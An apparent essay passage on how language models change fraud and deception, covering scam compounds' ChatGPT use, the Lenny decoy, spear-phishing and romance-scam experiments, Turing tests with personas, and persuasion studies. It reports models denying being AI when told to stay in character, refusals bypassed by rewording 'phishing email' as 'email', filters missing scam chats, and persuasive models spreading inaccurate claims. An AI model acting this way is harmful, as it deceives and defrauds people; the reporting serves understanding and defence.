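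The compounds also sort people much as Herley would recommend, but they do it after making contact. In the first few conversations, workers had to collect the target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. With plenty of cheap labour, a compound can use a plausible opening that attracts many unsuitable people, because it drops them after only a few messages, before the labour-intensive weeks of courtship begin.

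The compounds clearly relied heavily on scripts, but they are weaker evidence for the power of simple systems than the dating-site bots. Somebody had to read each reply, find the right passage in the manual and remember what the victim had said about his daughter. If fixed text had been enough, the syndicates could have run it on a computer and saved the cost of housing, guarding and feeding thousands of people. The scripts reduced the skill each worker needed, but the scams still used human understanding on a huge scale.

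The interviews are also limited because the researchers found many participants through charities and survivor networks, and the 87% figure comes from a single division. Still, accounts from 145 people in different positions are much better evidence of how the work is organised than a handful of emails in an inbox.

### Lenny

Scripts can also deceive fraudsters. Herley suggested using false positives against them by giving them plausible targets who would never pay. In the worked example above, 4,900 such replies, or about one for every 200 recipients, would cost the fraudster $20 each and wipe out the $98,000 profit.

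Lenny is a telephone decoy made up of 16 recordings of a man pretending to be old and rather confused. Users transfer unwanted calls to it. The software can't recognise speech, so it plays the next recording once the caller has stopped talking for 1.55 seconds. If the caller says nothing for seven seconds, it plays "Hello?" After the sixteenth recording, it repeats the last twelve indefinitely.

Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017), in *Using chatbots against voice spam*, analysed 200 recorded calls to the chatbot Lenny, of which 59 were scams and the rest were telemarketing or appeals for donations. The average call lasted 10 minutes and 13 seconds and had about 58 turns, counting both sides. Lenny started repeating itself in 72% of the calls, but only 11 callers said they were talking to a recording or an automated system. Five more noticed the repetition and said something was wrong with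 Lenny. Seven thought he had dementia or tried to reach his nurse, and four asked whether he was playing a prank.

The recordings succeed largely because the callers are following scripts too. A telemarketer usually opens with a greeting and a question that invites a "yes", such as whether Lenny is the person who deals with the electricity bill. In the second recording, Lenny says he has trouble hearing, so the caller repeats the question. The third recording is "yes", and the fourth is a more enthusiastic "yes" that typically plays just as the caller has explained the offer. In later recordings, Lenny tells rambling stories about his family, and the caller, hoping for a sale, waits politely for a chance to return to the offer. Lenny's age explains the repetitions and irrelevant answers, much as mental illness explained PARRY's.

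The Lenny recording occasionally fails when a caller insists on a specific answer. One salesman asked whether Lenny had a security system, refused to accept the cheerful "yes" as a real reply, and kept asking. Most callers had no reason to suspect a recording and didn't check for one. A salesperson who thinks he has found an interested pensioner also has an incentive not to check.

The ten-minute average exaggerates Lenny's success, because the owner of the system had chosen which calls to publish. Sahin and colleagues also obtained the log of all 19,402 calls over 18 months. Of these, 78% lasted less than two minutes, many because a transfer failed or an automatic dialler never connected a person. The 4,094 longer calls averaged 5.6 minutes. In Vice's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet's Favorite Telemarketing Troll*, the operator says only 1 to 2% of calls last more than ten minutes.

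The longer calls wasted 385 hours of callers' time. Sahin and colleagues put the cost of overseas call centres at 15 to 20 cents a minute, so the direct cost was about $3,500 to $4,600, plus whatever the callers might have earned from other people in that time. An estimated 500 people used the service, far too few to affect the industry. If many more did, call centres would probably learn to recognise the voice, so the researchers recommend a variety of characters and at least twenty recordings for each.

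### Closing the deal

Lenny only has to keep people talking, which is much easier than getting them to do something specific. Scammers' calls to Lenny were significantly shorter than those of telemarketers and fundraisers, and 89% of the scammers hung up without a proper goodbye, including every caller who offered fake technical support. Those callers need the victim to follow instructions on a computer, and Sahin and colleagues suggest that they gave up because Lenny never complied.

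A fraudster asking for money has to deal with the victim's particular worries. The victim may want to ask her son first, or her bank may have blocked the transfer. Fixed text can anticipate the common problems but not all of them, and a mistake at this stage could waste weeks of work. According to Gressel and colleagues, the compounds required workers to gain victims' trust and then hand them over to senior specialists. Insiders said the final stage needed improvisation and close attention to the victim's emotions. Most of the people interviewed had not been senior staff, so they knew more about the handover than about what happened after it. Managers may also have used the handover to keep coerced workers away from the money.

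Personal attention seems to make scams more effective. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), an analysis of scam reports, found that nearly half of the reports about scams based on relationships and trust involved a loss of money, the highest rate of any category. People who lose money may be more likely to file a report, so the rate among everyone contacted is probably far lower.

Even the final stage relies partly on cheap, ready-made material. A Chinese survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200, including the source code. The site displays invented profits, and the fraudsters often let the victim withdraw a small amount of real money early on, which is more convincing than anything they could write. When the victim later tries to withdraw the rest, they invent a fee that she must pay first, and so, like the prison chaplain in 1905,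 they ask for a smaller sum to release a larger one that doesn't exist.

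## What language models have changed in fraud

Scam compounds employ thousands of people largely because a fixed script cannot respond to whatever a victim says. Language models can give such responses at any hour and in many languages. Fraud would change a great deal if they did the work as well as trained scammers and for less money, but it is hard to tell from crime statistics whether that has happened.

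### AI in the FBI's figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of these complaints (roughly 2%) related to AI, with losses of about $893 million (roughly 4%). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, emails impersonating a company's executives to obtain payments for $30 million, and romance scams for $19 million.

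The true share could be much higher. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, and someone who received fluent, friendly messages usually can't tell whether AI wrote them. Investment scams cost more than $8 billion altogether, and the FBI infers from the gap between that figure and $632 million that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't show this, because it would be just as wide if most fraudsters never used AI.

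The same definition can also make AI look more important than it was. It would cover the case of a man who lost his savings to a fake company that claimed to trade shares with AI, even if a person wrote every message to him. Even when a fraudster did use a model, they might have got the money without it.

Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and to $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew about two and a half times in the two years before chatbots were widely available, and doubled in the three years after. This trend doesn't settle how much language models have added to fraud, because losses might have levelled off without them, but fraud could clearly grow very fast before them.

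### ChatGPT in the compounds

Gressel and colleagues' interviews with compound insiders provide the best direct evidence of how scammers use language models. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and copied out the reply ChatGPT suggested. They also used it to translate into Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages, and to rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as an upper-class professional's. Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. At least three-quarters of the insiders also described synthetic media, such as face-swapping software that let a worker pass for the person in the photographs during a short video call.

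More ambitious uses were rarer. Fewer than 35% of the insiders mentioned experiments such as having a model vary the opening "wrong number" text, or letting one worker chat with several victims at once. Nobody described a system that carried on the whole courtship by itself. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying a model company for automated access.

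The FBI puts losses to cryptocurrency investment scams at $7.2 billion and attributes most of these scams to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If the 34 insiders are at all typical, scammers used language models in scams that took billions of dollars. But they used them for work that manuals already partly covered, and nobody has measured how much extra money the models brought in.

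### Emails tailored to the reader

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. Tailoring emails by hand is slow. Researchers who looked up four people and wrote each of them an email took about 34 minutes per person.

Those researchers built software that did the same job for about four cents (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, 2026). It used GPT-4o to look a person up on the web, usually reading two to five sources, and compile a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets and described the wrong person for 4%. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" was usually enough to get one.

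The 101 participants, recruited around universities, had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers randomly divided them into four groups and counted how many clicked on a link. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary spam message, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the software's emails, and 56% for the software's emails with human corrections. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the software's emails could be from about 35% to 71%.

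Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier account of the experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, that the experts' email was the same for everyone in the group. It invited students of any subject to apply for research projects by a certain date. The software researched each person and wrote each one a separate email, but did no better than this one fixed text that suited a campus. A formatting fault complicates the comparison. It displayed the link differently in 11 of the 24 copies of the experts' email, and 72% of the people who got those copies clicked. About 5 of the other 13 recipients clicked, or 38%. Without the fault, the experts' email might have done worse than the software's, though the numbers are too small to tell.

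Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They assume that a successful fraud brings in $136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure they borrow from legitimate online marketing. An AI email would then earn about $1.72 on average, cost five cents and take a minute of labour. But they count 15 minutes of labour for each copy of the spam message and 30 minutes for each copy of the experts' email. A fraudster who sends one text to 10,000 people writes it only once, so most of AI's advantage disappears where one text suits everybody. The researchers expect a single text to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, which would make tailoring worth more.

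A much larger experiment tested this on the staff of a German university, TU Braunschweig. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's regular phishing training:

| Email | People targeted | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text by a person (a password reset) | 2,166 | 4.1% |
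| Fixed text by GPT-4o (a staff survey) | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by small open models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a researcher, in seven minutes each | 100 | 24.2% |

The open models, which anyone can download and run privately, had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Given only an email address, they searched the first five Google results, wrote a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and composed the message. Producing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours and cost around $120, or 3 cents each.

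Tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 among comparable people, less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues conclude. Their comparison overstates the effect because the fixed texts went mostly to people about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and those people clicked less than their colleagues did. The factor of 1.7 comes from comparing the tailored texts with fixed texts sent to about 600 people who did have a public profile. Just under 6% of them clicked on average, with a range of 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups.

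A fixed text still costs less per click than a tailored one. If delivery costs a cent per email, as Heiding and colleagues estimate, a click costs about 17 cents with a fixed text, about 40 cents with one tailored by a model, and over a dollar with one tailored by a person, even at a wage of $2.25 an hour. A fraudster with an endless supply of addresses would therefore do better to keep sending everyone the same email. Tailoring makes sense when the targets are few and each click is valuable, as in an attempt to break into one organisation.

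The university had told staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. It had also let the emails bypass its spam filter, but this seems to have made little difference, since the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

### A week with two strangers

A romance scam has to deceive its victim for weeks, while a phishing email has to work only once. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could carry out part of such a scam. They asked volunteers to text two new acquaintances on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, supposedly for research on how people form relationships online. One acquaintance was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The volunteers didn't know that the other was a program.

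Instant replies in perfect paragraphs would soon have revealed a chatbot, so the researchers built other software around the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each morning the program assembled the model's instructions from an invented life story, the day's agenda, summaries of previous days and the last 20 messages. It split the model's replies into short bursts, added typing errors and waited a few minutes before sending them. It also restarted the conversation after a long silence and went offline at night.

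The 22 people who finished the week gave the program significantly higher trust scores than they gave the human partner. They sent the program between 70% and 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. Ten did so for the program and four for the human.

This is a striking result for an old model, but the comparison probably favored the program. The employees lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, and nobody was forcing them to succeed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the program recommended a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred the tool itself. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. The volunteers praised the program for listening and showing interest in everything they said. A scammer with a dozen other conversations would find that hard to match, so some of the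 program's advantage may have come from unlimited time rather than greater skill.

The program made bad mistakes. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but smoothed this over by apologizing for being forgetful. One woman asked whether her friend was using AI to answer her, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The two may also have been fairly easy to tell apart for anyone who thought to try. If so, the program was good enough to deceive people who had no reason to test it, like far simpler programs before it.

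The model companies' safeguards did little to stop this kind of use. When given a short instruction to stay in character, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic denied being AI in all 300 trials. The researchers also ran 250 invented romance-scam conversations through three companies' content filters, which correctly identified none of them. Meta's filter had flagged 97.6% of conversations about fake tax demands, but those contain threats and demands for payment, while the messages in the early weeks of a romance scam are merely friendly.

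### When a wasted conversation costs two cents

Herley's fraudster prefers an absurd email because every reply from someone who will never pay costs him labour. The earlier example put this cost at $20 a person, with a million recipients, of whom 100 would eventually pay $2,000 each. Suppose a language model reduces the cost to two cents and nothing else changes:

| Approach | Profit at $20 per wasted pursuit | Profit at 2 cents |
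|---|---|---|
| Pursue all recipients | −$19,798,000 | about $180,000 |
| Plausible email | −$19,980 | about $179,800 |
| Implausible email | about $98,000 | about $100,000 |

Of the three emails, only the implausible one used to make money, and it now makes the least. Pursuing everyone is now profitable if at least one recipient in about 100,000 would pay, whereas before it took about one in 100.

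The lower cost also changes who gets hurt. At $20, a fraudster who could recognise likely victims fairly well pursued only about 5 of the 100. At two cents, with the same ability to recognise them, he would pursue 98 or 99, along with some 640,000 people who would never pay. People who show no obvious sign of being easy to fool lose the protection that his labour costs had given them.

Two cents is a low estimate for a courtship of several weeks, since each tailored email in the experiments cost three or four cents. But the cost doesn't have to fall nearly that far for the plausible email to earn more than the implausible one. The plausible email brings in $80,000 more from victims and attracts about 9,900 more people who never pay, so it earns more once each wasted pursuit costs less than about $8, enough for 200 messages at four cents each.

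The example leaves out several obstacles that a model does not remove. A fraudster can only talk to people who answer, so he could never pursue all million recipients. He needs accounts that networks don't block, and compounds paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a single profile. He also needs somewhere to receive the money. If cheap conversation attracts many more fraudsters, they will compete for the same 100 victims, and each will find fewer. The calculation also assumes that a model would get as much money from each victim as a person does, which nobody has shown.

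Language models may save the scam compounds little, since their labour was already cheap enough to produce believable opening messages. The models make a bigger difference to a fraudster working alone, who until now could get that much labour only by employing or trafficking people.

### Small models and strong ones

A small open model trained on examples from GPT-4o can already research a stranger and write a passable email for a few cents. Czybik and colleagues trained it this way because they found that small open models often struggled to write well-structured emails.

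Stronger models could do better. The human author in that experiment had the same sort of information and the same invented senders as the small models, but got more than twice as many clicks per email. The models' click rate was also lower for people with the longest profiles (6.3%) than for those with the shortest (12.7%). With longer profiles, the models paraphrased and wrote in more general terms, and fewer specific details reached the email. Well-known researchers may also be harder to fool, but they clicked on the fixed texts only slightly less than others did. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the small models.

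Better writing also helps against some automatic defences. When Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect suspicious emails, it flagged half of the emails written by the older GPT-3.5 but only 2% of those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same task, flagged every email the models had written. It raised no false alarms on the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Checking a thousand emails cost between $3 and $9. A fraudster with a better model therefore gains most against people and companies that haven't improved their filters.

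Long conversations probably require a more capable model than single emails do, because the model has to remember what the victim said days earlier and respond sensibly to bad news. The week-long experiment used two of the leading models of its time, and nobody has tried a small one in the same role. Ordinary programming provided some of the memory through the daily summaries, so a weaker model might do better than expected.

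Because language models can write in many languages, scammers can try the same scam on more people, and this mainly extends their reach without making the scam any more persuasive. A scam worker who knows no Portuguese, for example, can now court someone in Brazil.

It is harder to judge how much capability voice scams require. In "distress" scams, the caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with software that copies the person's voice. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025. The software has to copy the voice well, but a caller pretending to be frightened can use just a few scripted sentences. A long telephone conversation would require a model that understands speech and answers quickly, and the FBI's figures don't separate these calls from the short scripted ones.

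All the models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and by late 2026 anyone could download better ones. A company can watch for fraud by customers who use its models online, but it cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. Czybik and colleagues chose open models partly to imitate an attacker who avoids online services to keep his work secret.

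## Weak and strong systems compared in experiments

The most direct way to measure how much capability adds to a deception is to give weak and strong systems the same task and count how many people each one convinces. Researchers have done this with programs that try to pass for a person in a typed conversation and with programs that try to change people's opinions on political issues. Changing opinions is deception only when it leaves people with false beliefs, but the opinion experiments compare far more models than the conversation tests do.

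### A judge, a person and a machine

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) put ELIZA and several modern language models through the same test. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. After at most five minutes, the judge has to decide which one is the human. If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would pick the program about half the time.

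The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each played four games as the judge and four as the human partner. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the judges knew one partner was a human and the other an AI. This made the test harder for a program than most real deceptions, where the target has no such warning, as with the vice president who argued with DOCTOR.

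The language models worked from one of two written prompts. The short prompt contained the rules of the Turing test, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. The longer prompt added the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. ELIZA used its usual DOCTOR script. The table shows how often judges took each program for the human.

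| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |

### Why ELIZA matched GPT-4o

ELIZA could have scored 23% without convincing any judge, because a judge who has no idea will pick it half the time. If judges guessed in 46% of the games and recognised ELIZA in the rest, it would win 23%. Jones and Bergen accept that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive.

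Many judges explained that they chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote that "they were sarcastic", and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. People who have used modern chatbots, which nobody had in 1966, expect them to be polite and helpful, so ELIZA's evasions can look like those of a bored or hostile person.

GPT-4o probably lost for the opposite reason, that it wrote too much like an AI. Judges rarely tested what their partners knew. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they most often cited writing style when explaining their verdicts. A model that answers everything fluently is easier to identify, because ignorance was one of the better clues that a partner was human. Judges who relied on that clue tended to be right.

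The comparison also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because ELIZA had its therapist's role while GPT-4o was told only to seem human. In an earlier test, judges who talked to one partner at a time took GPT-4o with a persona for a human in 77% of games, so the 21% it scored here with poor instructions is far below its best.

### What the persona added

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges, but each group was small. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games without the persona and ELIZA won 31 of 133, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. So GPT-4.5 probably had some advantage over ELIZA even with the short prompt, but the persona, a few paragraphs of instructions, added about three times as much.

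A person wrote those paragraphs, so part of the success came from the operation rather than the model. Bergen makes a similar point in UC San Diego's account, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) provides some evidence on whether a good persona can make up for a weak model. In its public online test, each judge talked to a single partner. ELIZA passed as human in 22% of its games, more than GPT-3.5 did with any prompt (20% at best). GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, and real people passed in 66% of their games.

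The best prompt described a sassy young person who types carelessly in lower case, is bad at maths and never writes a full sentence when a word or two will do. GPT-4 reached its 50% pass rate with this prompt, while GPT-3.5 passed in only 14% of games. GPT-3.5 played just 28 games with the prompt, but that is enough to rule out a pass rate close to GPT-4's. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 with each of the other three prompts that the results list for both models.

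A persona therefore works only if the model is good enough to play it. The persona also makes the task easier, because an introvert with little general knowledge can give short answers and admit ignorance. ELIZA's therapist and PARRY's paranoid patient had the same advantage, but their programmers had to build the role into the rules, whereas anyone can describe a new character to GPT-4.5 in plain English.

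GPT-4.5 with a persona succeeded roughly three times as often as ELIZA, even though the judges knew that a machine might be answering. That is a large gain for a program that has only one chance with each person, but an operation that contacts strangers in bulk might gain as much by sending three times as many messages. In the 2023 test, more than a fifth of the verdicts on ELIZA were "human". Some of those judges may have been careless, since judges also took a third of the real people for machines.

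### Longer games and other judges

Five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with games of exactly 15 minutes. The 205 judges, all online workers, exchanged a median of 22 messages with each partner. ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%. LLaMa with the persona won 56% of its games, and GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59%.

Extra time thus hurt the simple program but did not make the other systems recognisable. It may have hurt them somewhat too, since LLaMa had won 65% of the shorter games against online workers. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.5, though it is the newer model. The longer games could explain this, or the persona may have suited GPT-4.5 better, since Jones and Bergen had picked that persona and GPT-4.5 together.

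A high score here also depends partly on judges' expectations. Judges compared each partner with their own idea of how a human types, and GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than the actual humans did. It had instructions to act like an introvert who uses slang, which the humans did not. If people came to associate slang with chatbots, the same persona might start to fail.

A small test in Finland suggests that less familiar languages offer little protection. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in Finnish, in which the researchers expected the language and culture to give the model away. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, so they may have a modest ability to spot the model.

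*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated two possible reasons why people fail to tell AI from humans, that the differences have vanished or that people look for the wrong ones. It used single written answers instead of live chat. The answers responded to short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking. Each of 3,824 people read one answer by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5, and had to say which was which.

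Telling AI answers from human ones was much harder with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. On a scale where zero means guessing, people asked to find the AI's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When asked to find the human's answer, their score fell from 1.10 to 0.27. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could still distinguish human answers from GPT-5's about 92% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4's.

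Judges correctly treated length as a sign of AI when they judged GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. They kept relying on length with GPT-5, even though its answers weren't longer than people's, and made little use of the dense punctuation and lack of typing errors that still distinguished the model's writing. Frequent chatbot users picked up on these clues when asked to find the AI's answer. In the live tests of 2026, however, neither chatbot use nor knowledge of language models predicted who would judge well.

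Stronger models are also better judges. GPT-4 did worse than people at this task, while GPT-5 scored above 2 and beat them easily. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave models pairs of dialogues and asked which was between two humans. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time, and newer and larger models generally did better, with clear exceptions. Greater capability could therefore help defenders as well as deceivers, but a detector that is wrong in more than a fifth of cases would flag many real people as AI. GPT-5's success in the story experiment may also not carry over to a deceptive model, because nobody had asked the models there to sound human, and a persona that makes typing errors would remove one of the best clues.

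### Larger models and single messages

Opinion experiments can measure small differences between models more precisely, because they record how far each person's opinion moves. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), 24 language models wrote 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten US political issues. The 25,982 American participants read a message by a model, one by a human researcher, or nothing, and then said how far they agreed with the position.

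A message from a model of average size shifted opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Larger models did better, according to the rule

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger model's size ÷ smaller model's size)

where ln is the natural logarithm and size is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size adds 1.26 × 0.69 = 0.87 points, whatever size it starts from. Going from 7 billion parameters to 14 billion brings the same gain as going from 150 billion to 300 billion, though the second step adds more than 20 times as many parameters. This is what the researchers mean by sharply diminishing returns.

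The researchers describe the leading models of the time as barely more persuasive than models a tenth of the size. This slightly understates the difference, because the rule implies a gap of about 2.9 points, half the average effect. Direct comparisons support their description better. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion. But with only about a thousand readers per model, the study could easily have missed a difference of a point or two.

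Hackenburg and colleagues examined why larger models were more persuasive. The only reliable predictor of a model's persuasiveness was a measure of whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Message length, readability, emotional language and moral language did not reliably predict it. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on the first measure persuaded nobody, and once the researchers controlled for that score, size no longer made a significant difference.

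This analysis was not planned in advance, but it makes sense. A very small model fails because it writes nonsense or argues for the wrong side, and a model that avoids these mistakes has little room to improve in a single short message. The leading models already had perfect scores, and none of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. So writing one adequate political message seems to require some minimum capability and not much more.

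### Conversations with 19 models

A conversation leaves more room for skill, since the model can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The study covered 707 issues, and the model argued for a position chosen in advance. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

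The researchers measured a model's scale by compute, the total amount of calculation that went into its initial training. They then tried several other ways of making models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.59 |
| Different post-training of the same model (GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Software that picks the most promising reply (open Llama models) | 2.32 |
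| An instruction to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 |

Post-training is the further training that turns a text-predicting model into a usable assistant. OpenAI changed the post-training between the two versions of GPT-4o, and this increased persuasion by more than the 3.19 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in compute would add. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

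Scale still mattered considerably over the whole range. The largest model had roughly 64,000 times the compute of the smallest, which amounts to a gain of more than seven points at 1.59 points per factor of ten. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, however, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points per factor of ten, and it could have been zero or negative. Differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of scale there. Either way, once a model can hold a competent conversation, its size is a poor predictor of how persuasive it will be.

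Post-training changes the model itself, adding a narrow kind of capability that may not show up in tests of mathematics or coding. But the instruction to use facts comes from the person running the system and takes little effort.

### A small model with a strong editor

Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, produced the result that has attracted the most concern about misuse. Its average persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

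The method went as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone, with a record of how far each person's opinion moved.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far. A model trained to give scores of this kind is called a reward model.
3. At every turn the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

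The small model relied on a much stronger one to choose its replies, so the experiment doesn't show that a model running on a laptop can do the same alone. Copying the method exactly would require access to OpenAI's training service and tens of thousands of conversations with people who had agreed to report their opinions. A smaller reward model might work nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test one. Their simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, brought no significant gain (0.26 points).

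Participants earned their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average, over nine minutes, so payment alone does not explain how long they talked. They had, however, signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory may be getting people to sit through a demanding political discussion at all. A better model would not obviously remove that obstacle.

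These results also reflect only the opinions people gave immediately afterwards. When the researchers contacted some of them again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is impressive for nine minutes of text, though the effect was still measured in answers on a scale, not votes or money.

### More claims and more errors

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. When told to use evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Techniques that psychologists have recommended, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

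Many of these claims were false or misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 of them, and professional fact-checkers largely agreed with a sample of its ratings. Of the rated claims, 81% were more accurate than not. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use evidence and 78% under other instructions. Selection by the reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 points, and the newer post-training of GPT-4o lowered its accuracy by nearly 13 points.

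The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Errors seem to be more a side effect of filling a conversation with factual claims than a cause of persuasion.

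A participant who changes his mind because of 25 claims, nine or ten of them wrong, can still be deceived. He may leave with several false beliefs that serve whoever set the model's goal. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most effective settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start, while nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

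More capable models were not reliably more truthful. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones made fewer errors. But in one experiment, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about as often as the small Llama model and about 13 percentage points more often than the much older GPT-3.5.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested more recent models on 19,145 Americans recruited online. The first experiment, in August 2025, compared four models with a type of video that real campaigns use, in which a person argues for one side for 30 to 60 seconds. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by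 20.3 on average.

These figures measure how many more people supported the policy, so they are not comparable with shifts along a 100-point scale. Watching the advertisement took less time than chatting with a model that typically wrote over 600 words, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from longer exposure. Campaigns also show videos to people who would never start a political conversation with a chatbot.

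The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models. In arguments about the minimum wage with people who held the opposite view, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the stated position of 16.7% more people than in the control group, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5, 13.6% for Gemini 3 and 10.7% for Grok 4. The models ranked in the same order on immigration.

General ability does not explain this order. Grok 4 came last, although its developer had reported that it scored twice as high as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. The instructions could also matter more than the model. GPT-5's effect across both issues was 20.4 points with a plain instruction to persuade and 11.0 with an instruction to use information. Using information seemed to help Claude and Grok a little. Hackenburg and colleagues had found it the best of eight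 strategies, so a strategy that works for one generation of models may make the next less persuasive.

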